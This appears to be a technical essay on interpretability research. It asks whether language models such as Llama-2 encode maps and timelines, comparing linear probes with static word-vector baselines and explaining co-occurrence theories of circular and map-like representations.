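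A probe with an R² of 0.01 can order places within countries better than one with an R² of 0.88, because only 4% of the variance in latitude lies within countries. The new probe's within-country correlation is 0.55, so it can explain about 30% (0.55²) of that variance, which is about 1% of the total.

The original probe ordered places less well because it had a different job. Nearly all of its error depended on getting the country right, so it needed large weights on the directions that separate countries. Any variation along those directions within a country then moved its predictions too. Suppose the number for Norway is 1.1 for Oslo and 0.9 for Tromsø, perhaps because Oslo appears more often in text about Norway. Suppose also that another number is 1 in the north of a country and −1 in the south. With a weight of 60 on the first number and 5 on the second, the probe predicts

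Oslo: 60 × 1.1 − 5 = 61

Tromsø: 60 × 0.9 + 5 = 59

The order is wrong, even though the second number alone would have put Tromsø further north. After the country averages are removed, large weights on the country directions no longer reduce the probe's error, so a new probe can rely on the second number.

So Llama-2-7B contains considerably more information about position within countries than the standard probe recovers. The low correlations of 0.35 and 0.23 are due as much to the probe as to the model. The same removal did not help with dates, where the correlation within centuries was 0.12 before it and 0.13 after.

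The new correlations still don't show whether the model has a map. The probe was trained on other places from the same countries, so it could have learned that Scottish places are in the north of Britain and Bavarian ones in the south of Germany. This would be sorting by region instead of by country. Some names even include a state or province. A stricter experiment would remove the country averages and also leave whole countries out of the training data. If the new probe could order towns within an excluded country, the activations would have to contain a direction for north that is shared between countries.

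### Are region hold-outs a fair test?

Barenholtz made the hold-out test harder by removing a whole continent at a time. Every representation he tried, including static word embeddings, then did worse than guessing the mean. For Llama-2-7B, R² was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, compared with 0.89 for both when he split the places at random.

On this test, a probe can score below zero merely because it has no information about the missing region. R² compares the probe's squared error with that of a baseline that always guesses the average of all the places, including those hidden from the probe. Suppose there are two equally large groups of places, one at 10 degrees west and the other at 10 degrees east. If a probe is trained only on the eastern group, its best guess for the western one is 10 degrees east, an error of 20 degrees. The overall mean is zero, so the baseline is off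 by only 10 degrees. With each group left out in turn, R² is 1 − 400/100 = −3.

A model can also fail the test even if it represents every place's location accurately. Suppose it stores longitude as a circle, using the cosine and sine. If the Americas are left out of the probe's training data, most of the remaining places lie between 0 and 180 degrees east, and a linear probe can place them fairly well using the cosine alone. But that probe would put New York, at 74 degrees west, in Central Asia, because 74 degrees east has the same cosine. For Llama-2-7B, the median longitude error for the omitted Americas was 152 degrees. This is not evidence that the model uses a circle, because the word embeddings produced errors almost as large, and a probe that put the Americas near the average location of the other continents would also be far off.

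Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling*, describe a dispute over the same problem among researchers who make environmental maps, who disagree about how to test predictions of quantities such as forest biomass. Random splits exaggerate accuracy when the data are clustered, because most test points have a close neighbour in the training data. Leaving out whole blocks often understates accuracy, because it forces the model to extrapolate further than it would in use. In one study they cite, R² for forest biomass in central Africa ranged from 0.14 to 0.53 depending on the validation method. They regard interpolation and extrapolation as two ends of a continuum and recommend a split that matches the predictions the map is for.

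Probing researchers want to know whether the layout comes from the model or from the probe's training data, rather than to get coordinates for an unmapped continent. Linnenbrink and colleagues acknowledge that work aimed at explanation may need other methods. Leaving out a region is a sensible way to keep the answer from the probe. Success on a missing continent would be impressive, but failure would be hard to interpret, because it could mean either that the model has no map or that a linear probe cannot extend the map beyond the data it was trained on.

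Barenholtz's results for dates show that a probe's errors are much larger when it has to extrapolate. He divided the historical figures into five periods of equal size and left out each in turn. For the three middle periods, which have training data on both sides, the median error for Llama-2-7B was between 97 and 133 years, compared with 101 years for a random split. It was 509 years for the earliest period and 337 for the latest. The probe can therefore roughly place a missing period if it was trained on the periods before and after it. It does little more than that, since always guessing the middle of the missing period would give a median error of about 50 to 60 years.

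The pattern is less consistent for places. When Asia was left out, the median error in latitude was only 6.5 degrees, perhaps because other continents cover the same latitudes. But the error was 19.5 degrees when Africa was left out, even though other continents cover its latitudes too, so extrapolation can't be the only reason for the failures.

### A mesh of reference points

Gurnee and Tegmark conjectured that the model might contain a "discretized hierarchical mesh" rather than a pair of axes for latitude and longitude. The mesh would be a set of reference points at several scales, with each place stored as a weighted mixture of the nearest points at each scale. A village outside Lyon, for example, might combine Western Europe at the coarsest scale, France and Switzerland at the next, and Lyon and Geneva at the finest. Gurnee and Tegmark expected larger models to have more reference points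 and finer scales.

In such a mesh, the same representation can sort places by country and order them on a map. The invented probe from earlier has weights of 30 for Egypt and −30 for South Africa. If Nairobi's activation is half "Egypt" and half "South Africa", the probe predicts a latitude of 30 × 0.5 − 30 × 0.5 = 0, which is about one degree off. The probe was not trained on any Kenyan cities, but it can place Nairobi because the mixture reflects where Kenya lies. If the activation held only a yes-or-no label for Kenya, the probe would have no information about Nairobi's latitude.

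The mesh would also explain why a missing country ends up in the right direction but the wrong position. A mixture whose weights are nonnegative and add up to one always lies between its reference points, so a country at the edge of the map, described only through its neighbours, would be placed too close to the centre. But a town near a border has words in common with both sides, so a model that represented places purely by shared vocabulary might produce similar mixtures, and the hold-out results don't rule out such a model.

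Later work found something similar to one level of a mesh, though for a much simpler quantity than location. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku places line breaks in fixed-width text. To do this, the model has to track how many characters the line already contains. A linear probe predicted this number with an R² of 0.985, which might suggest that the model stores it along a single straight line.

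Gurnee and colleagues found ten features that respond to overlapping ranges of the number of characters in a line. One responds to roughly 35–55 characters and another to 45–65. Usually two are active at once, and their relative strengths indicate where the count falls between them. The average activations for each count form a twisting curve, almost all of which fits into six dimensions. When the researchers replaced the part of the activation in those six dimensions with the values for another count, the model changed where it broke the line.

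They compare the features to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular place. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) predicts that if neural networks generally use this strategy, they will have many local features that together cover a space, rather than single features for global directions. The experiment cannot show that Llama-2 has a mesh for geography, because it tested character counts, which aren't grouped by country. It does show that a language model can use overlapping reference points even when a linear probe fits an almost perfect straight line.

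Gurnee and Tegmark suggested looking for the model's own coordinates with sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into simpler features without using latitudes and longitudes as training labels. Features that switch on and off at national borders would support the country-label explanation, while features that fade gradually across borders, at several scales, would support the mesh.

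## How much geography is already in word associations?

In *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, the psychologists Louwerse and Zwaan (2009) mapped cities from newspaper text without a neural network, fourteen years before Gurnee and Tegmark published their maps. They reasoned that cities close to each other tend to be mentioned in the same stories. If so, a record of which words appear together should contain a rough map, and a probe could find it there and also in a language model.

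### Maps from word counts

Louwerse and Zwaan computed static word embeddings for the names of 50 large US cities, using samples of three newspapers from 1994 to 1996. Their method, latent semantic analysis (LSA), counts how often each word appears in each paragraph, then compresses the counts into a vector of 300 numbers for each word. Memphis and Nashville get similar vectors if they appear among similar words, even if no paragraph mentions both. Louwerse and Zwaan then used multidimensional scaling to arrange the cities on a plane based on the similarity of each pair, with similar cities close together.

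The procedure received no coordinates, and the resulting arrangement of cities contains only relative distances, so it does not show which way is north. After being turned and stretched to fit the real map, the arrangement correlated with it at 0.53 for the *Wall Street Journal*, 0.43 for the *Los Angeles Times* and 0.28 for the *New York Times*. When 28 students in Memphis marked the same cities on a blank sheet, their average positions correlated with true longitude at 0.81 and latitude at 0.83, compared with 0.29 to 0.61 for longitude and 0.32 to 0.44 for latitude from the newspapers.

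News stories often open with a city and its state, so shared state names could explain part of the result. Louwerse and Zwaan therefore repeated the test with direct co-occurrence counts from a trillion words of web text, and got a correlation of 0.32. The method also works in other languages. In *The Chinese Route Argument*, Louwerse, Hutchinson and Cai (2012) found correlations of 0.57 for 48 cities using Chinese books and 0.53 for 50 Middle Eastern cities using Arabic texts. Pairing estimates and cities at random gave an average of 0.13.

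Word associations contain geographic information even about fictional places. Louwerse and Benesh (2012), in *Representing Spatial Structure Through Maps and Language*, found that co-occurrences of city names in *The Lord of the Rings* and *The Hobbit* predicted the cities' longitude and latitude in Middle-earth. When they asked people to place the cities, those who had read the books and those who had memorised a map gave very similar answers.

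These maps could come from explicit statements ("Nashville is north-east of Memphis") or from how often writers mention two places together. Avery, Goldstone and Jones (2020), in *Reconstructing Maps from Text*, used artificial text to separate the two. They invented maps of 20 cities and generated 10,000 statements about each, such as "A is north of B" or "A is near B". Every pair of cities came up equally often in one version of the text, while nearby pairs came up more often in the other.

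Four standard methods, including LSA, mostly failed to recover the maps when all pairs of cities were mentioned together equally often, even though the text included how every pair was related. The correlation with the true map was below 0.5 in 22 of 24 tests. When nearby cities were mentioned together more often, it was at least 0.67 in 23 of 24. So standard word vectors get their geography mainly from which cities appear together, and make little use of the stated relations between them. A different kind of model, which stores every statement and compares contexts only when queried, could recover the maps from equal mentions, so the information was in the text.

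### Adding known coordinates

A probe's training data contains true coordinates, which these early maps did not use. Known coordinates can help a great deal. *Grounding the Ungrounded* (Recchia and Louwerse, 2014) used the same 50 US cities and web text, but assumed that the locations of 1,283 other American places were known. For each city, the study found the known places that appeared with it unusually often, given how common the names were, then discarded outliers and averaged the locations of the rest. The correlation with the true map was between 0.78 and 0.91, depending on the number of neighbours used. It had been 0.32 without known locations and with cruder counts.

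Gupta, Boleda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes*, used a method closer to modern probing. They trained regressions on vectors from Word2Vec, a static embedding method, for 260 countries and 1,645 cities, and tested them on a fifth of each. Distances computed from the predicted coordinates correlated with true distances at 0.88 for cities and 0.49 for countries. Of dozens of numerical facts about countries, latitude and longitude were predicted best. The regression also predicted international dialling codes well, since these follow geography, but did worse than guessing the mean on a set of country codes assigned roughly alphabetically.

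Some of its mistakes seem to come from association. It placed Nauru and French Polynesia, which are in the Pacific, in the Indian Ocean. Gupta and colleagues suspect that this was due to their association with better-known islands there, such as the Seychelles and Mauritius.

Konkol, Brychcín and colleagues (2017), in *Geographical Evaluation of Word Embeddings*, compared 16 sets of word vectors on 440 cities with one-word names, 124 for training and 316 for testing. They predicted points on a globe instead of latitude and longitude, which avoids the jump in longitude at 180 degrees. Latent semantic analysis trained on Wikipedia did best, with a mean error of 1,437 kilometres, compared with about 10,000 for random placement. The worst errors mostly involved cities that share a name with a more famous person or thing. The vector for "Kobe", for instance, reflects the basketball player Kobe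 Bryant more than the Japanese port.

In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) probed Word2Vec and five of the early language models that had begun to replace static embeddings like it, testing how well each encoded the coordinates of 3,527 cities. With a linear probe, Word2Vec's mean error was 3,447 kilometres. Only the larger version of BERT had a lower error, at 3,077, and GPT-2 had the highest, at 4,498. With a nonlinear probe, Word2Vec had the lowest error, at 2,612. Liétard and colleagues concluded that the language models had learned a limited amount of geography, and not much more than Word2Vec.

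Gurnee and Tegmark attribute this disappointing result to the models' small size, since the largest had 345 million parameters. The amount of training text may also have mattered. Liétard and colleagues report that the Word2Vec vectors were trained on 150 billion words of news and BERT on 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia. We can't tell from either explanation how much a larger model would outperform word vectors on the same places.

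### Word vectors on the Llama-2 lists

Barenholtz made that comparison for two of Gurnee and Tegmark's lists, the world places and the historical figures. He kept their division into training and test items and their ridge regression, and changed only the input. In place of a Llama-2 activation, each name got the average of its words' static vectors. Names with no known word dropped out, which left 85–92% of places and 97–98% of people. These are the R² values on test items:

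| Input to the probe | Coordinates | Year of death |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Word2Vec | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| fastText | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.88 | 0.79 |

Probes on word vectors thus reach more than half the R² of the famous Llama-2 maps, but it is less clear that word associations are responsible. Garg's decoders, which used only spelling, scored 0.61 and 0.60 on the same two lists, though they could be nonlinear and covered every name. A probe on word vectors can use some of the same cues, such as "Iowa" in a name, even if the vector for "Iowa" were arbitrary and carried no associations.

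Llama-2's input vectors, before any layer has processed them, are no better than static word vectors. Averaged over all the tokens of a name, they gave an R² of 0.53 for latitude, 0.60 for longitude and 0.52 for year of death. The model's layers must therefore add the rest, and they must do more than pool the tokens of the name. Little of the gain comes from the activations being longer than the static vectors. When Barenholtz compressed the activations to 300 numbers, the length of the static vectors, R² for latitude fell only from 0.88 to 0.86.

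### Telling the vectors which place is meant

An average of word vectors has the problem that Konkol and colleagues found with Kobe. It also has a second problem, which is that a name often means something its words do not. Barenholtz therefore tried vectors from Wikipedia2Vec, a method that gives every Wikipedia article its own vector. Training adjusts an article's vector to predict the words around links to that article and to predict which other articles it is linked with. The vector is still static, but it represents one particular place or person. Only 89% of the places and 63% of the people have such vectors, so he scored every method on just those items.

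| Input to the probe | R², latitude / longitude | Median error, places | R², year of death | Median error, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, average of words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
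| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

Much of the language models' lead disappears when they are compared with the entity vectors, which match Pythia-2.8B's R² on coordinates. On year of death, the entity vectors beat Pythia-2.8B and are statistically indistinguishable from Llama-2-7B. The second and third rows use the same method and text, so the rise from 0.61 to 0.79 for latitude must come from having a vector for the place itself rather than for the words in its name.

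The entity vectors look worse by median error. Half of Llama-2's predictions fall within about 760 kilometres of the true location, but for the entity vectors that distance is about 2,450 kilometres, roughly from London to Athens. Pythia has the same R² as the entity vectors but half their median error.

A tie in R² can hide such a difference because R² depends on squared errors. Suppose one probe misses four cities by 7 degrees each, and another misses three by 3 degrees and the fourth by 13. The squared errors sum to 196 in both cases, but the median error is 7 degrees for the first probe and 3 for the second. Pythia's predictions must follow a similar pattern, with many good ones and a minority of very bad ones. Some of the bad ones are probably for names that the model matched to the wrong place or failed to recognise. The entity vectors avoid such mistakes because Barenholtz had already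 matched each name to its article. Their map is blurred but has few very large errors, so its R² is better than its median error would suggest.

### Which words carry the signal

To find out what a probe on word vectors might be using, Barenholtz took 15,923 common words, leaving out a list of country names and geographical terms. He measured how similar each word's GloVe vector was to the vector of each place name, then correlated that similarity with the places' latitude and longitude.

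Words associated with the east included "learnt", "organising", "centred" and "privatisation", all British spellings. Words associated with the west included "ucla", "purdue" and "anaheim", the names of American universities and cities. Words associated with the south included "dengue", "madagascar" and "australians". Those associated with the north included "theorem", "transcript", "xerox" and the names of American politicians, a mix that Barenholtz does not interpret. The strongest correlations were about 0.45.

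He picked these words because their correlations were extreme, so they illustrate the signal but don't prove anything about it. They suggest that the signal is coarse. British spelling separates Britain, India and Australia from the United States, which helps in guessing longitude on a list full of American places but not in deciding whether Leeds is east of Liverpool.

In a more systematic test, Barenholtz removed the directions in the GloVe vectors that correspond to a group of words, then retrained the probe. Removing the directions for country names lowered R² for latitude by 0.095, about three times as much as removing the same number for random words of similar frequency. Removing the directions for "north", "south" and other compass terms had no more effect than removing those for random words, which fits Avery and colleagues' finding that standard word vectors make little use of directions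 stated in text. No group was essential, and even without country names the probe kept about four fifths of its R² for latitude, so the signal is spread over a large part of the vocabulary.

### Removing what word vectors predict

Similar scores don't show that a language model and a set of word vectors have the same information, since each could be right about different places. Barenholtz measured the overlap by predicting each name's activation from its static vector and subtracting the prediction:

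remainder = A − SB

A contains the activations, S contains the static vectors, and B contains the weights that best predict A from S. He fitted B on training items without using coordinates or dates, then trained a new probe on the part of A that S did not predict.

The subtraction removed at most a third of the variance in the activations, but most of the information the probe had been using. For Llama-2-7B, R² fell from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39 for coordinates, and from 0.78 to about 0.3 for year of death, depending on the static vectors used. Removing random directions with the same amount of variance, or repeating the procedure with static vectors assigned to the wrong names, left the scores almost unchanged. Giving the probe the static vectors as well as the activations raised R² by at most 0.01, so Llama-2's activations already contain nearly all the location information that a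 linear probe can extract from the word vectors.

The subtraction cannot show that Llama-2's geography is mostly word association. Suppose S held readings from a satellite receiver at each place instead of word vectors. The true coordinates would predict part of the activations, and subtracting that part would bring the probe's R² close to zero, but this would not show that Llama-2 contains a satellite receiver. Any two sources that are right about where places are will overlap in this way, whether each stores a map, a set of associations or a list.

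Both sources also encode which country a place is in, so Barenholtz removed the country averages from the activations and repeated the subtraction. For Llama-2, the within-country correlation fell from 0.55 to 0.46 for latitude and from 0.53 to 0.39 for longitude. When he removed random directions instead, the correlations were 0.54 and 0.52.

After subtracting what averaged word vectors can linearly predict, about 70% of Llama-2's information on latitude within countries remained, and a little over half of its information on longitude, measured by squared correlation. Entity vectors might account for more, because they order places within countries better than averaged word vectors do. Llama-2 ordered people only weakly within centuries, and the same subtraction removed almost all of that order.

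### How far the comparison goes

Barenholtz presents the entity vectors as an existence proof, not a fair competitor. They show that fixed associations can support a high R² once someone has supplied the right article, whereas a language model must work out from "Kobe" alone which Kobe is meant. The vectors also come from English Wikipedia, the source of the two lists. An article about a village usually links to its province and its neighbours, so a vector trained on those links is closer to a compressed encyclopaedia than to a record of word associations. However, the test also puts associations at a disadvantage because static vectors ignore word order and context, and better use of the same statistics might close more of the gap.

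The choice of items also limits the comparison. Places with an entity vector are easier for every method. Llama-2's R² for latitude was 0.89 on these places and 0.70 on those without an entity vector, where no comparison is possible. The largest model in the study was Llama-2-7B, released in 2023. The 70-billion-parameter version did better on Gurnee and Tegmark's full list of historical figures, so the tie on year of death might not hold even within the Llama-2 family. Models of late 2026 could be further ahead, or they could be better mainly at recognising which place a name refers to.

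Barenholtz treats static vectors as an example of surface statistics, but he does not conclude that language models lack a world model. Someone who regards Llama-2's R² of 0.88 as evidence of a map could reply that Wikipedia2Vec, with an R² of 0.79, has a blurred map too. But on that view, a high R² is not enough to infer a world model, because a table of fixed vectors also counts as having a map.

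### A baseline for every probe

He proposes that researchers report every probe result next to the score of static embeddings on the same items. This test takes little effort and requires no access to the language model. He also asks them to report how large a model's advantage is, and whether the model only sorts items into the right groups more reliably or also gets the order within groups and the layout between them right.

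The choice of baseline also matters. Llama-2-7B has a large lead over averaged word vectors on year of death, but almost none over entity vectors. Reporting both baselines would show how much of the lead comes from recognising whom or what a name refers to. For the world list, a spelling baseline should also be reported, because it does as well as the averaged vectors.

None of these baselines can settle the question for places whose word associations agree with their location, and most places are like this. Barenholtz suggests testing items whose location or date differs from what the surrounding words suggest. The islands that Gupta and colleagues' regression misplaced are obvious candidates. If a probe on a language model were trained without the other Pacific islands and still put Nauru in the Pacific, resemblance to the Seychelles could not be the reason. Richer associations might still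 explain the result, since writers often mention Nauru together with its Pacific neighbours.

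## Why do word statistics produce maps, lines and circles?

Static word vectors contain a rough map of the world, even though they are trained only on which words appear near each other. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. Writers tend to mention two places together more often when the places are close in space, and two dates together more often when the dates are close in time. Karkada and colleagues prove that if how often two words appear together depends only on this closeness, the word vectors vary in smooth waves across the map or the calendar. These waves produce circles for months, curved lines for years and sheets for places, and a linear probe can recover coordinates from them.

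### From counts to vectors

Common words appear near almost everything, so raw counts mostly measure how common two words are. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this. If P(i) is the probability of word i, and P(i, j) is the probability of finding i and j near each other, then

PMI(i, j) = log [P(i, j) / (P(i) × P(j))]

The denominator is the probability of finding the two words together by chance. If "Oslo" would appear near "Bergen" 10 times by chance in a body of text, but actually does so 20 times, the ratio is 2 and the PMI is log 2, or about 0.69. Words that appear together exactly as often as expected by chance have a PMI of 0.

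Karkada and colleagues work with a close relative, the normalised co-occurrence:

M(i, j) = [P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)] / ½[P(i, j) + P(i)P(j)]

For Oslo and Bergen, M is (20 − 10)/15 = 0.67, almost the same as the PMI. M is easier to handle because it always lies between −2 and 2, whereas two words that never appear together have a PMI of minus infinity.

In earlier work, Karkada and others had shown that training Word2Vec is approximately a search for vectors whose dot products match M. (The dot product of two vectors is what you get by multiplying their matching numbers and adding up the results.) The best solution uses the eigenvectors of M. An eigenvector v is a list of numbers, one per word, that multiplication by M only rescales:

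Mv = λv

The scaling factor λ is the eigenvalue. If each word gets d numbers, the best choice is to take the d eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues and give word i the number √λ × v(i) for each eigenvector v. The word vectors therefore keep only the strongest patterns in the co-occurrence table.

### Four seasons on a circle

We can work this out by hand for an invented table of four words, the names of the seasons. Suppose M is 1 for a season paired with itself, 0.5 for neighbouring seasons and 0.2 for opposite ones.

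| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Spring | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Summer | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Autumn | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |

The table has four eigenvectors, and the top row is enough to find each eigenvalue.

| Eigenvector | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 2.2 |
| (1, 0, −1, 0) | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 |
| (0, 1, 0, −1) | 0.8, by the same sum from the second row |
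| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 1 − 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.2 |

The first eigenvector gives every season the same number. Researchers usually subtract the average vector before plotting, which removes this eigenvector. The next two have equal eigenvalues, so they contribute equally to the plot. Scaling each to length 1 and multiplying by √0.8 puts winter at (0.63, 0), spring at (0, 0.63), summer at (−0.63, 0) and autumn at (0, −0.63). The seasons lie on a circle in calendar order, although the calculation used only similarities.

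The last eigenvector raises winter and summer by 0.22 and lowers spring and autumn by the same amount. In three dimensions, this bends the circle into a saddle, shaped like a Pringle crisp. Karkada and colleagues found the same saddle in word vectors for the twelve months.

### The general rule

If the seasons have angles of 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, the second eigenvector is the cosine of the angle, the third is the sine, and the fourth is the cosine of twice the angle. This happens because the invented table has translation symmetry, which means that similarity depends only on distance:

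M(i, j) = C(distance between i and j)

For months, this requires January and February to have the same value as November and December. The function C can have any shape. For n words spaced evenly around a circle, Karkada and colleagues prove that the eigenvectors are always waves. A word at angle θ has the coordinates

√(2λₖ/n) × (cos kθ, sin kθ), for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on,

where k is the number of times the wave repeats around the circle. (If n is even, the fastest wave has only a cosine, like the seasons' last eigenvector.) The eigenvalue is the sum over all words of C × cos(kθ), with θ measured from any one word.

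If similarity falls off smoothly with distance, the slowest waves have the largest eigenvalues. Neighbouring words have nearly equal values in a slow wave, so their high similarities add to the eigenvalue, whereas in a fast wave neighbours have opposite signs and those similarities subtract from it. This is why the seasons' last eigenvalue is only 0.2. A plot of the two strongest components therefore shows a plain circle, and the faster waves appear as ripples in further dimensions.

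Real text comes close to this symmetry. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, measured month co-occurrences in 17 million words of Wikipedia. They replaced each value with the average for all pairs the same number of months apart, and these averages explained 87% of the original variance.

### Lines, sheets and spheres

In a list of years, the last year does not connect back to the first. Karkada and colleagues solved this case for a similarity that falls exponentially with the gap between years, which fits counts from Wikipedia well. The eigenvectors are still waves, but they no longer come in equal pairs. The slowest wave rises through most of the period, which puts most years in order. The next wave is high in the middle and low at both ends. Plotted against each other, the two waves form a horseshoe rather than a straight line.

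Word vectors for the years 1700 to 2020 matched the predicted curves, apart from kinks at the two world wars. Wikipedia has so many articles about events in the war years that their co-occurrences depend on more than how far apart the years are.

For places, the waves run across a map, and the slowest change gradually from one side to the other. Karkada and colleagues tested this on the 48 contiguous US states. The states don't form an even grid, so the researchers computed the eigenvectors numerically from a table in which the similarity of two states depended only on the distance between their centres. The resulting patterns resembled those in word vectors, in a text-embedding model and in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google.

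This is weaker evidence than the results for months and years. The comparison was by eye, and for Gemma it left out the strongest component, which mainly separated two-token names such as "West Virginia" from the others. It also covered only 48 states, far fewer places than Gurnee and Tegmark's world list.

Storan and colleagues show that the slowest waves on a sphere are the three coordinates of a point on its surface. If the same held for places on Earth, longitude would form a loop. They tested the idea on the night sky, using published activations from Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion parameters. In their plot, 75 of 188 stars and constellations lay close to their true positions on a sphere, and the average cosine between predicted and actual directions across all the objects was 0.92. Shuffling the objects lowered this to 0.12. Vectors built from only four stargazing guides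 scored 0.55, compared with 0.22 for shuffled objects. The choice of guides favoured a good result, because Storan and colleagues selected them from 24 astronomy books on the grounds that objects close in the sky tended to appear together in them.

### Kilometres or borders

Places in the same country may appear together more often than equally close places on either side of a border. If so, the same calculation sorts places by country. Suppose Lyon and Nice have a similarity of 0.5, as do Bonn and Kiel, while each French city has a similarity of 0.2 with each German one. Apart from the constant pattern, the pattern with the largest eigenvalue is (1, 1, −1, −1), which separates France from Germany. Its eigenvalue is 1 + 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 1.1, while the patterns that separate two cities in the same country have an eigenvalue of 0.5.

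*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) applies this argument to WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a tree from general to specific. Words co-occur less the more steps apart they are on the tree, and vectors with more dimensions capture finer levels of the hierarchy.

The theory is therefore compatible with both sides of the argument about country labels. It predicts a smooth map if co-occurrence depends on distance, and nested groups if it depends on borders. Real text probably contains a mixture of both, which would fit Barenholtz's finding that models sort places by country well but order them less well within countries.

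### Why a linear probe can read the coordinates

A linear probe can only form weighted sums of the components, so it recovers a coordinate if some weighted sum of waves comes close to a straight line. For a position x between −1 and 1, school trigonometry gives such a sum:

x = (2/π) × (sin πx − ½ sin 2πx + ⅓ sin 3πx − …)

The first wave alone explains 6/π², or 61%, of the variance, which is also the most that a probe for longitude can explain on a plain circle. Two waves explain 76%, three explain 83% and ten explain 94%. With R waves, the unexplained share is roughly 0.61/R.

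The number of components this requires depends on the number of dimensions. Around a circle, every frequency brings a sine and a cosine, so ten frequencies need 20 components. On a two-dimensional map the waves can run in any direction, and reaching the tenth frequency takes about 316 components. In general, r components contain frequencies up to about r^(1/D), where D is the number of dimensions. Karkada and colleagues prove that the best probe's unexplained share of the variance shrinks at least in proportion to

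r^(−1/D)

Halving this limit takes twice as many components for dates and four times as many for places. The typical error in years or degrees shrinks more slowly, as the square root of the limit, because variance is measured in squared units.

This could explain why Gurnee and Tegmark's probes needed only a few principal components to put places in roughly the right order, but many more to get the distances right. The proof assumes evenly spaced points on a grid that wraps around at the edges, but places on a map aren't arranged that way.

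Karkada and colleagues trained probes on sets of 60 years from 1900 to 2020 and tested them on the remaining years. As the probes used more components, the error on the training years fell at about the predicted rate. The error on the test years rose sharply near 60 components, where a probe without a penalty on large weights can fit all 60 training years exactly. Adding the penalty removed the rise.

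### Deleting the months

The circle of months can form without data on how often months appear together. Karkada and colleagues built M for the 25,000 most common words in English Wikipedia, then set every entry for a pair of months to zero, the value it would have if those months appeared together only as often as chance predicts. Vectors of 1,000 numbers computed from the edited table still put the months on a circle in the right order, and the dot products between months came close to the deleted values.

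Other words supplied the missing information. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" has the opposite pattern. In a smaller test, a table of the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the circle, even with all the month pairs deleted. With the numbers "one" to "seventeen" in place of the seasonal words, the months came out in the wrong order.

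The invented seasons show how this is possible. We can add "ski", "blossom", "beach" and "harvest", each behaving exactly like one season, and then set all similarities among the four season names to zero. Winter still has a similarity of 1 with "ski", 0.5 with "blossom" and "harvest", and 0.2 with "beach". The eight-word table again has an equal pair of eigenvalues, now 1.29, and its eigenvectors place the season names on a circle in the right order. The radius shrinks from 0.63 to 0.42, and it would shrink less with more seasonal words.

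The result depends on the vectors having few dimensions. If their dot products matched every entry in the table, they would match the zeros too. With 1,000 numbers per word, the vectors can reproduce only the strongest patterns, and season is one of them because it affects so much of the vocabulary.

Karkada and colleagues formalise this with a latent variable, a hidden quantity that influences many words at once. Here it is the time of year, t. Each word i has its own peak season tᵢ, and its probability rises when t is close to that season:

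P(i | t) = P(i) × [1 + g(t − tᵢ)]

The function g is highest at zero and averages zero over the year. If the season is the only thing that connects two words, averaging over the year gives

P(i, j) = P(i)P(j) × [1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ)]

where K is a function determined by g. Co-occurrence now depends only on the time between the two words' peak seasons, so translation symmetry follows from the model and is no longer an assumption. The eigenvalues of the seasonal waves also grow with the number of seasonal words, whereas deleting the month pairs changes only 144 of 625 million entries.

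The same mechanism could explain why Barenholtz's probe on word vectors still worked without the directions for country names, since many other words also vary with location.

### Circles in language models

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found circles for days and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B by grouping features from sparse autoencoders. They then asked models questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, they moved the activation for the named day to another day's point on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with an average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the other day's whole activation.

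GPT-2 represents days of the week and months as circles, but it can't do arithmetic with them. It correctly answered 8 of 49 questions about days and 10 of 144 about months, when guessing would get about 7 and 12. A need to do this arithmetic therefore doesn't explain the circles, but the co-occurrence of words in text does.

A model can also represent months as a circle without doing its arithmetic on that circle. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B works out which month is six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, and only later converts 14 to February. When they copied the intermediate result into an ordinary addition problem, the model tended to answer 14 and never gave a month. This is compatible with the interventions by Engels and colleagues, because the circle can encode which month the question names while an ordinary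 addition mechanism computes the answer.

The space between the points on a circle may have no meaning. Engels and colleagues had seen "very late on Monday" shift towards Tuesday in Mistral 7B, as if the circle represented continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, measured such shifts in Llama-3.1-8B. Mentioning a clock time moved a day's position by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as much. Pushing an activation around the circle towards the next day had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted. The co-occurrence theory assigns positions to the seven day names and doesn't require anything between them.

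### Curved number lines

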